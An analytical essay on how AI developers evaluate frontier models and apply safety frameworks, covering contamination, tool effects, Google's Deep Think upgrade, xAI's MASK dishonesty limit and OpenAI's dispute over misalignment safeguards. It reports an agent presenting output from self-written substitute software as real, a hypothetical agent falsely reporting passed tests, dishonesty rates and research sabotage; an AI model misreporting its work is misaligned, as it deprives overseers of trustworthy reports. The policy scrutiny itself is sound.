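OpenAI had run the same biology test with a browser before. In April 2025, a helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3 with browsing scored 43%, one point above the median expert. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that o3's score with browsing had fallen below the expert median after further efforts to remove contamination, so the earlier figure had evidently been too high. The new score was still for a model that could search the web, so OpenAI could have published a decontaminated browsing score for Codex alongside the score without browsing.

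Developers can reduce contamination in such a test by blocking the websites that carry the questions and answers. The model can still use the rest of the web, but copies spread, and people discuss benchmarks in places that no block list covers. Blocking also doesn't remove answers that the model saw during training. In its system card for o3, OpenAI acknowledged that online discussion of ProtocolQA might contaminate the test even when a model could not retrieve the answers directly.

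Unpublished questions do more to prevent contamination. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a set about practical laboratory knowledge and never released it, so a model with browsing can find background information but no answer key. With browsing, o3 gained 7% on this set, while the smaller o4-mini gained nothing. The other biology tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex card also use questions that are not public. One contains 156 questions based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories, with changes to any that came from a publication. OpenAI does not state whether Codex could browse during these tests, but contamination would have been a weak reason to disable browsing.

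Such questions are expensive to produce. Specialists wrote the set based on 52 procedures, independent experts reviewed it, and 12 more provided a human score for comparison. Evaluators can sometimes avoid this expense by leaving the browser on and reading the record of what the model did. OpenAI did this with o3 on a set of freelance programming jobs whose solutions might have been online, and found that its models were not searching for them. Evaluators have to repeat the check for each new model, since a more resourceful one may start searching for solutions.

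### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

Two OpenAI releases in 2025 suggest that a risk classification may change when the tools do. In April the company judged o3 to be below High in biology, though it wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could operate a visual browser, run code in a terminal and connect to a user's files. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and called the decision a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High.

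OpenAI did not publish biology tests that show whether ChatGPT agent crossed the threshold because of its browser and terminal or because it was a new model from the same family as o3. Some of its tools were not new either, since o3 could already browse the web and run Python code, and OpenAI had tested o3 with browsing on some of the biology questions.

The browser's effect can be separated from the new model's on simple factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 questions with short answers, OpenAI reported 49% accuracy for o3 without browsing in April and 95.4% with browsing in July, and attributed the improvement to the browser. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4%. Almost all of its gain over the April score came from a tool that o3 already had, and the new model added nothing further. But browsing should help most when the answer is on a web page, so dangerous laboratory work may be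 different.

The closest evidence on biology comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. It found the agent roughly level with o3 on tasks where searching and combining sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot. On 15 hard virology questions, which SecureBio had picked because o3 usually failed them, the agent failed too. On ten questions that depended on a thorough search of the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

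SecureBio had also chosen those ten questions because o3 usually got them wrong, and a different model will often look better on questions chosen because another model failed them. But SecureBio had chosen the hard virology questions in the same way, and the agent showed no gain on those. This suggests that retrieval made the difference, although ten questions is a very small sample.

An accident during the testing suggests the same thing. Partway through, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on the two sets of ten questions that SecureBio was running at the time. This was far from a controlled experiment, because the shorter answers involved less reasoning as well as fewer tools, and SecureBio had no results on the same questions from before the change.

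Other results fit the tool explanation less well, because ChatGPT agent had nominally more capable tools than o3 but could not always use them. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They rated it highly on biological knowledge and lower on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults. In one of SecureBio's tasks, the agent failed to install design software, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as if it came from the real program.

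OpenAI's caution may also have changed. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the card, found that the agent performed similarly to models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI explained that recent increases in ability might each look minor but could together put a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids the baseline problem of comparing each release only with the one before it. It also means that two models with fairly similar scores were classified differently, mainly because the company weighed the uncertainty differently.

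OpenAI could have measured the effects of the model and the tools separately by running the same biology tests on four combinations: o3 with its original tools, o3 with the agent's tools, and the new model with each set. If the agent's tools had improved o3's results as much as the new model's, the tools would account for most of the gain. If only the new model had improved, training would have mattered more, perhaps because it taught the model to use those tools well. OpenAI did not need this comparison to classify ChatGPT agent, which it tested as a whole. It would need the comparison before adding a terminal and a better browser to an older model. If the tools accounted for most of the gain, the older model's classification would no longer hold, even without retraining.

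### What newer cards cover

xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, has closed part of the gap between its tests and its products. For SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, the company ran its hacking tests in Grok Build, the coding agent that it sells. It removed the production safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and measured refusals separately. Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the known software flaws in one test and scored 39.8% in another that used flaws in real web applications. Outside evaluators also received a version without restrictions. These results tell readers considerably more about a working hacking agent than the single CyBench figure did.

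Neither this card nor SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, contains multi-agent results. The company does not mention a multi-agent mode for either model, so the omission is a gap only if customers can use one. The company has also dropped AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and neither card includes another test of instructions planted in the material an agent reads. Coding agents read a lot of material written by strangers, and in the last published results such attacks succeeded a third of the time.

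SpaceXAI also states that its results on refusing harmful chat requests apply to Grok Build. Grok 4.20's results are a reason to doubt this. The single agent refused essentially every harmful chat request but had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm. The newer cards include an agent test with harmful requests, but it covers only hacking. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or borderline requests in that test.

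Grok 4.20's dishonesty rate cannot be compared with those of later models because the scoring changed. The newer test does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20's single agent to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.9% for Grok 4.6, but much of that drop may come from the new scoring.

The published tests of Grok 4.6 have a new gap at the model's highest reasoning setting. Users can choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning, and SpaceXAI reported several engineering and coding results at both "high" and "xhigh". The higher setting added about one point on two coding tests and raised the score on an electronics design test from 53% to 60%. The hacking and biology results all come from "high" or have no separate figure for "xhigh", so readers cannot tell whether the higher setting brings the model closer to a safety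 threshold. The results also cannot substitute for tests of Grok 4.7, which the company released in September on a larger base model, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the model might have read about those flaws during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another way to deal with such contamination, an additional version of the test built only from flaws of the previous three months. A model is less likely to remember answers to questions this recent, though the test will need new ones for each new model. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, when it has the right tools and access. OpenAI therefore specified the kind of set-up its rating applies to, which xAI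 did not do for its conclusion about Grok 4.20.

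## Google's Gemini releases and reliance on earlier evaluations

xAI tested one mode of Grok 4.20 thoroughly and applied its hacking conclusion to both. At Google, the name of a mode stayed the same while the model underneath it changed. The mode is Deep Think, in which Google's Gemini models spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer. When Google upgraded it in February 2026, the company at first relied on the safety evaluation of an older model.

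### The Deep Think upgrade of February 2026

Google released the upgrade on February 12 to Ultra plan subscribers and to selected researchers and companies. The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test whether a model can work out unfamiliar logical patterns. Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had scored 31.1%.

Google released the upgrade without safety results. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google added that it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's revised position was that its safety framework did not strictly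 require new tests for this upgrade, but that it had run some anyway and would share them soon.

On February 19, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Google's own pages support most of that inference. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results. A later Google DeepMind page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, describes the mode as built on 3.1 Pro and lists its February scores. They include 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and a rating of 3,455 in competitive programming, the same three figures Google announced on February 12 under the name Gemini 3 Deep Think.

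Gallagher also calls 3.1 Pro "an entirely new model", which is more debatable. Google developed it from Gemini 3 Pro, and since April Google has counted two versions as the same model under its framework if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. By that definition, the spokesperson's first answer may have been loosely true. But the Midas Project wanted to know about the new version, and Google had evaluated an earlier one.

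The model card dates the results only to February 2026, so it doesn't show exactly when Google tested 3.1 Pro. If Google finished before February 12, it tested the model before launch but published the results a week late. Otherwise, customers had the model before the full evaluation was complete. The additional evaluations that Google mentioned may have been the ones in the card or a smaller set.

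Most of the jump on ARC-AGI-2 came with the new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, which accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between the old score and the new one. (Deep Think might have added more to the older model, which had more room to improve.)

Before this was known, Noam Brown of OpenAI defended Google on the assumption that only the mode had changed. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could already build a system stronger than Deep Think from existing models. In his view, Google should have measured what Gemini 3 Pro could do with a large budget when it first released the model, and launching Deep Think would then have changed little. Mowshowitz replied that this holds only if outsiders could build a scaffold as good as Google's, and that otherwise the scaffold needs its own tests. He added that even if outsiders could match it, Google's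 scaffold makes an expensive ability easier for casual users to reach. The argument did not fit the February upgrade, but it will apply whenever a developer improves a mode without changing the model.

### What Google found when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's framework sets capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels, and lower alert thresholds that signal when a model is approaching them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the company ran a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and that the model reached none of the critical levels. The earlier evaluation's conclusion about the thresholds was therefore correct.

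Several of the underlying results had changed, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks scored against human work, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. These tests measure situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances. Its ability to change people's beliefs was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

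Google's first reply to the Midas Project was weakest on hacking. The company relies on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. This is a reasonable argument for applying an old result to a somewhat stronger model, but it didn't apply to hacking because Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold there. Google gave this as the reason for additional hacking tests in the card.

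Google tested the hacking abilities of 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, which xAI had not done for its two modes. Deep Think did considerably worse once Google accounted for its higher running costs, and it did not appear more capable even with a large budget. For the other four subjects, including biological and chemical weapons, the card gives only Deep Think results. Testing the more powerful mode is normally the cautious choice, but the hacking results are a reason to check which mode is more powerful for each subject. A mode that is much better at puzzles may be no better at a dangerous task, or could be worse.

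Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests but found the card far too thin for a frontier model. The card gives each subject a short paragraph and refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) for more about the evaluations and safeguards. That report can explain Google's methods, but it came out three months before 3.1 Pro, so it cannot show how the new model performed.

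### Missing and late cards in 2025

The delay in February was not Google's first. The company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 as an experimental release, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that on April 2 a spokesperson told a reporter that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming", but that a week later Google still had not published a card. The card it eventually published was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. OpenAI had also been weeks late with the card for Deep Research.

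An experimental label can keep a model out of the public record. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it only as an experimental model. Customers may take the label as a warning to expect faults, but it does not make the model less capable for someone who wants to misuse it.

In August 2025, Google gave its Deep Think mode a separate model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. Six months later, it launched a much stronger version of Deep Think without a separate card.

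### Google's rule for testing later versions

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force in February, Google would assess a new frontier model for its first release outside the company, and a later version if it had gained new abilities or improved materially. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% seems material on any ordinary reading.

Google could have reached the opposite conclusion from the text in two ways, though it has not said that it used either. The rule covered later versions of a model but did not mention modes, so Google could have treated Deep Think as a mode of Gemini 3 Pro and decided that it had no new version to assess. That reasoning fails if Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The framework also let Google skip steps of an assessment if it judged that an earlier assessment was "still appropriate".

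Google replaced this rule on April 17, 2026, with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A new frontier model still gets a full evaluation, now called a critical capability assessment, before its first release outside the company. For a later version, Google first checks whether its abilities have risen materially, looking at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. Google then considers whether the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks, and may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to find out. The new version gets a full evaluation only if both are true.

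In version 3.0, Google promised a new assessment after any large jump because the jump might have undermined the earlier justification. Version 3.1 treats that possibility as a separate condition, so Google can now accept that a model has improved a great deal and still decide that the old evaluation is good enough.

The second condition makes some sense, since a model may become much better at drawing or translation without becoming any more able to help with a weapon. The wording is also fairly cautious, since Google has to act if it believes the increase *could* undermine the justification. However, the framework's only example of such an increase is a new version that reaches a critical level the previous version had not, and Google would normally need a full evaluation to establish that. The lighter tests can give an early indication, but with a small computing budget they may miss much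 of what a model can do, as AISI's hacking results showed.

Google's framework is still weak on new modes of running a model. Google usually checks for a material increase after a round of post-training, but a developer can add a scaffold or allow longer reasoning without any training, and the framework sets no check for that case. Google says its full evaluations use suitable scaffolds and enough computing power to reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. This helps if Google predicts those systems well, but an evaluation cannot include scaffolds invented after it.

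Version 3.1 also adds an exemption for low-risk releases outside the company, such as access for a small number of trusted testers. Google may skip the full evaluation if its internal reviewers find that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a critical level. Assuming the worst about an untested model is sensible, and outside testers need early access to find problems before a launch. But the framework sets no maximum number of testers or time limit, and the reviewers work for Google. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement overall, mainly because it added lower thresholds and stronger security, but criticised its continued reliance on internal judgment.

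### Six small releases

Version 3.1 is clearer than its predecessor about the baseline. In an invented example, a developer has fully evaluated a model that scores 50 on a general benchmark, and its rule requires a new full evaluation after a gain of 10 points or more. The developer then releases six updates, each scoring 4 points higher than the one before.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain since the last full evaluation |
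|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | 50 | none | none |
| Update 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 62 | 4 | 12, so a full evaluation |
| Update 4 | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 5 | 70 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 6 | 74 | 4 | 12, so a full evaluation |

A developer that compares each update with the previous release never finds a 10-point gain, so it follows its rule and still ends up selling a model 24 points better than the last one it fully evaluated. If it compares each update with the last fully evaluated model, the rule requires a new full evaluation at the third update and again at the sixth.

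Google's text uses the second baseline, measuring change "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment". Version 3.0 named no baseline. The glossary's example is less carefully worded, because it compares a model with "the previous version", but the main rule is clear enough that Google would have trouble defending the weaker reading.

This baseline also limits how long Google can use its second condition to put off an evaluation. Suppose Google decides at the third update that a gain of 12 points does not undermine the earlier justification. Because the baseline stays at 50, the gap grows to 16 points at the fourth update, 20 at the fifth and 24 at the sixth and last, which makes each decision to wait harder to defend.

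Even with the right baseline, up to two updates in a row can go without a full evaluation, so the safety buffer has to cover their combined gains. If gains of just under 10 points can go untested, the alert threshold must be at least 10 points below the critical level. Otherwise, a model could pass both between two evaluations. The buffer is harder to set in practice, because a point on a general benchmark does not correspond to a fixed amount of skill at hacking or biology.

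Google also chooses the benchmarks, and the February upgrade shows how much the measured gain depends on that choice. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, the new Deep Think gained 53.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 but only half a point on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that combine text and images. On Humanity's Last Exam, it gained 10.9 points without tools and 7.6 with search and code execution. Of these two gains, only the one without tools would have required an evaluation under the invented 10-point rule. Google's framework sets no numerical threshold, so its staff must decide how to weigh such results, and outsiders cannot tell in advance which increases will lead to an evaluation.

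The definition of a model also leaves room for judgment. A new model always gets a full evaluation before a general release, but a new version gets one only if it meets both conditions. The original training run determines whether a release is a new model or a new version. Outsiders often don't know which training run a Gemini model came from, and they can't rely on its name, because a developer can renumber an old model or, as with Deep Think, reuse an old name for a new one.

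### When one model's evaluation can cover another

A developer can most safely rely on an earlier evaluation when the model tested then was more capable than the new one. If a thorough test shows that a large model is below a capability threshold, and a smaller related model is no better at anything the threshold covers, then the smaller model is below it too. This argument might work for a release like Gemini 3 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro and whose model card came out a month after Pro's. Repeating every test on Flash could be expensive and reveal little.

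The argument depends on the smaller model being weaker at the dangerous task itself. A lower average score does not establish this, as Deep Think's hacking results show from the other direction. A small model with extra training in chemistry could outperform a large one in that subject alone. The large model must also have been tested with tools at least as good as those the small one will have in use. Price matters too, because someone who can afford one attempt with an expensive model may be able to afford fifty with a cheap one, and fifty attempts with the weaker model might be more likely to produce a success.

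Results about behaviour carry over less well than results about capability. A smaller model may give less accurate information about explosives but refuse fewer requests for help with them. In Gringras's experiments, the same scaffold made some models safer and others less safe. A developer would therefore need to test refusals again even when it can reasonably skip the capability tests.

If the larger model reached a threshold, its evaluation cannot show that the smaller model stays below that threshold. The developer can apply the same safeguards to both models or test the smaller one separately to show that it does not need them.

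A developer that relies on the evaluation of a less capable model, as Google first did for Deep Think, has to show that the older model was far enough below the threshold that the improved model would not reach it. The exemption for similar models in the European Union's code of practice raises the same issue.

Reliance can also form a chain. If a developer relies on model A's evaluation for model B, and then does the same for model C because C is similar to B, C may differ a good deal from A, the only model tested. This is the baseline problem spread across several documents. Google's model cards refer to one another in this way, although a reference does not always mean that Google skipped a test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ran new severe-risk tests but referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, known limitations, and risks and mitigations. A reader who wants to know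 whether the safeguards kept pace with the model's improved hacking skills is therefore sent to a card that predates the improvement.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robotics model built on its Gemini 3.5 Flash. For details of the architecture and training data, it referred readers to the 3.5 Flash card, which sensibly avoids repetition. Relying on the earlier card in the same way would be a poor reason to skip tests of what the model does when it controls a machine, because the evaluation of a chat model would not cover that.

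Google's release schedule makes the baseline a practical concern. Its index dates the model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May 19 and September 2, 2026, which is four models in about 15 weeks. The dates and names do not show how much each model improved or which ones had a full evaluation. As of July, Google DeepMind's page of full safety reports appears to have listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, which was then eight months old.

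### The Gemini 4 releases

Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A much newer full report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), followed that month. It runs to more than 90 pages, unlike the short summary for 3.1 Pro. It assesses weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control separately, and also covers elicitation, tests by outside organisations, and the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately did badly. The report gives later Gemini 4 releases a recent baseline.

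The first of them came 15 days later, on October 28, when Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported that Carbon was substantially better than Argon at coding and office work, and that it was initially available only to selected cybersecurity defenders while Google collected feedback and worked on its safeguards. Google made Carbon generally available on November 10, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

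A private release to chosen defenders could fit the exemption for low-risk deployments, but there is no evidence that Google used that exemption for Carbon. Even if it did, the exemption would have covered only the 13 days before the general release. After that, whether Google needed a full new evaluation depends on whether Carbon is a new model. Google called it "our next frontier model", which suggests that it did need one. If Carbon came from the same original training run as Argon, it would count as a later version, and Google could rely on the Argon evaluation unless both conditions were met. Since Carbon is stronger than Argon, particularly in a dangerous subject, Google would need to show that Argon had been far enough below the critical level for hacking.

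Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Neon is a better candidate for reliance on an earlier evaluation, because the results for Carbon, a more capable related model, might cover it. That argument is strongest if Carbon had a full evaluation. If Google relied on Argon's evaluation for Carbon and on Carbon's for Neon, neither newer model would have had a full evaluation of its own.

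As of November 23, Google's index of model cards included Argon but neither Carbon nor Neon. Google may still have tested both models, since the index can lag behind and the results may have been published elsewhere. In February, Google published the card a week after releasing the model, and the card described a full evaluation. Until Google publishes a card, though, customers who already have the model can't tell whether its evaluation is late or Google is relying on an older one.

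## Models declared outside a safety rule: GPT-4.1, Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex

With Deep Think, Google first argued that an older evaluation covered a new release. A developer can instead claim that a safety rule doesn't apply to its model, so no test or safeguard is required. OpenAI took this position on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI took it on Grok Code Fast 1. In each case, whether the rule applied depended on what kind of model it was.

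### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. When the company added the model to ChatGPT a month later, it defended the decision by saying that GPT-4.1 had no new modality (a kind of input or output, such as sound) and was less capable than o3, then OpenAI's strongest model.

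Critics replied that GPT-4.1 beat existing models at coding. It scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing test, compared with 33.2% for the older GPT-4o. Gains in coding matter for safety because hacking uses much of the same skill.

Both sides could be right, because OpenAI had not defined "frontier model". The day after GPT-4.1's launch, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release". The new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. If it means only a company's best model, the company can release any number of strong models just below that one without a system card. If it covers any model near the limit of what AI can do, GPT-4.1 was a reasonable candidate. OpenAI itself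 did not keep to the narrow meaning, since its card for o3, published two days after GPT-4.1's launch, also covered the smaller o4-mini.

The framework covers any release, frontier model or not, that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. These reports are internal documents on how OpenAI will contain a model's risks. The framework's examples include an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". GPT-4.1's improvement at coding was significant, but only OpenAI knows whether it was unexpected. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model.

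OpenAI had a decent case that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to reach High in biology, because it had judged the stronger o3 to be below that level. This reasoning holds only if GPT-4.1 was also weaker than o3 at the dangerous tasks. OpenAI could have published a page making that argument, with both models' scores on the severe-risk tests. Instead, it said only that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, without giving outsiders any evidence to check.

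In May, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with results for several models, including GPT-4.1. The results covered refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. They were useful, but they did not include the biology and hacking tests that the framework's thresholds depend on.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the limit on dishonesty

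xAI's rule was much more exact. In a framework dated August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK asks a model a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks the same question plainly to find out what the model believes. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, describes an item in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes in that role but no when asked plainly, MASK counts the first answer as a lie.

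Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI released the model anyway. It wrote that the results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding agents and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model did worse than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking. xAI suggested that part of the high dishonesty rate might come from safety training that taught the model to answer any request without a clear prohibited purpose.

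The framework has no exception for coding models or weaker models. The closest it comes is in its last section, where xAI calls it "conceivable" that the benefits of deployment outweigh the risk indicated by a benchmark for some "type of release". That might cover a coding model, though xAI's example is releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills only to trusted parties, because it would help defenders more than attackers. Grok Code Fast 1 went to ordinary customers, and in the card xAI did not weigh benefits against the MASK result or cite this section.

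xAI also undercut its own argument. Near the start of the card, it notes that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model" and gives this as the reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests, MASK among them. It relied on general use to justify the test and on coding use to discount the result.

As a claim about honesty in general, xAI's argument is backwards. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a payroll program and run its tests. The agent edits nine files and reports that every test passed, when two failed. A person chatting with a model can often check a doubtful answer elsewhere, but the payroll customer may never open the nine files, so most of what they know about the work comes from the agent's report. xAI put the MASK limit in its framework's section on loss of control, on the grounds that deception might increase that risk. An agent that can change files and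 run code has more opportunity to do harm than a chatbot does, an objection Gallagher also makes.

A better argument for the release is that MASK may not measure the kind of honesty that matters in the payroll case. A model that plays along as a zoo's marketing assistant might still report failed tests accurately. xAI ran MASK without a scaffold, so the 71.9% describes the bare model in conversation and doesn't show how often the coding agent lies about its work. Even the AI Lab Watch post, which says the limit was unconditional, describes MASK as nearly irrelevant to the danger of a model pursuing its own goals.

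If that is right, though, a pass on MASK is as uninformative as a failure, and xAI should have replaced the test for all its models. It could also have measured honesty inside a scaffold. It ran the same model's biology and hacking tests in a scaffold because it expected tools to improve the results.

xAI had an opportunity to write in a coding exception that December, when it revised the framework to comply with California's new law. xAI (2025) kept the limit in the same words and added no exception. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of MASK, so Grok 4.20's 27% is not strictly a score on the test that the limit named.

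In the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty and based the decision to release on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". A model that scored 71.9% today would therefore not break any published xAI limit. The company writes that it reviews "the risk tiers" for each category of risk but does not list any tiers. The sentence about tiers appears word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was published a month earlier and does list them.

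### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

The Midas Project complained that this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put these in place. The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework that matches each threshold with a risk and a list of safeguards.

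| Column | Relevant words for High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Threshold | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk |
| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

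Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a major cyberattack. The autonomy condition appears in the risk column. The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written, so a High rating and large-scale use inside the company are enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI applied the autonomy condition to the safeguards column as well.

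OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose, which is to match each safeguard to a risk. The only risk in this row that involves a misaligned model begins with autonomy. A model that cannot act for long without direction would have trouble sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

Two other passages in the framework support the Midas Project's reading. In one, OpenAI plans to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. Cybersecurity is one of those categories, so the disputed row would add little to this rule if it already depended on autonomy. In an appendix, OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can satisfy the requirement for misalignment safeguards, and a claim can only satisfy a requirement that already applies.

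Outside readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when this version came out, said that reaching High in cybersecurity "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote after the complaint that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Gallagher adds that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion.

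OpenAI had raised the issue itself in a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require the safeguards only when long-range autonomy was also present, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

### The burden of proof on autonomy

The two readings differ in practice mainly when nobody knows whether a model is capable of long-range autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was incapable of it. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement does not apply until there is reason to think that the model is capable of it.

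Nobody knew whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, because OpenAI had no good way to find out. In the card, OpenAI admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

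OpenAI rated the model High at hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had applied the first standard to both, the rule would probably have required the safeguards under either reading.

The system card gives mixed evidence on the model's autonomy. The model completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI concluded that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, a security company, and OpenAI's simulated networks had fewer defences and distractions than real ones.

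The two abilities also overlap. A model can count as High if it can automate a cyber operation from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out. A model that could do this would already have much of what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy, although OpenAI's definition of that term also includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

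If the safeguards were required, OpenAI had, by its own account, not met the standard. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. Still, it took the monitoring as a sign that the model was unlikely to be misaligned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, likewise found low rates of deception, but found the model much better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when instructed to.

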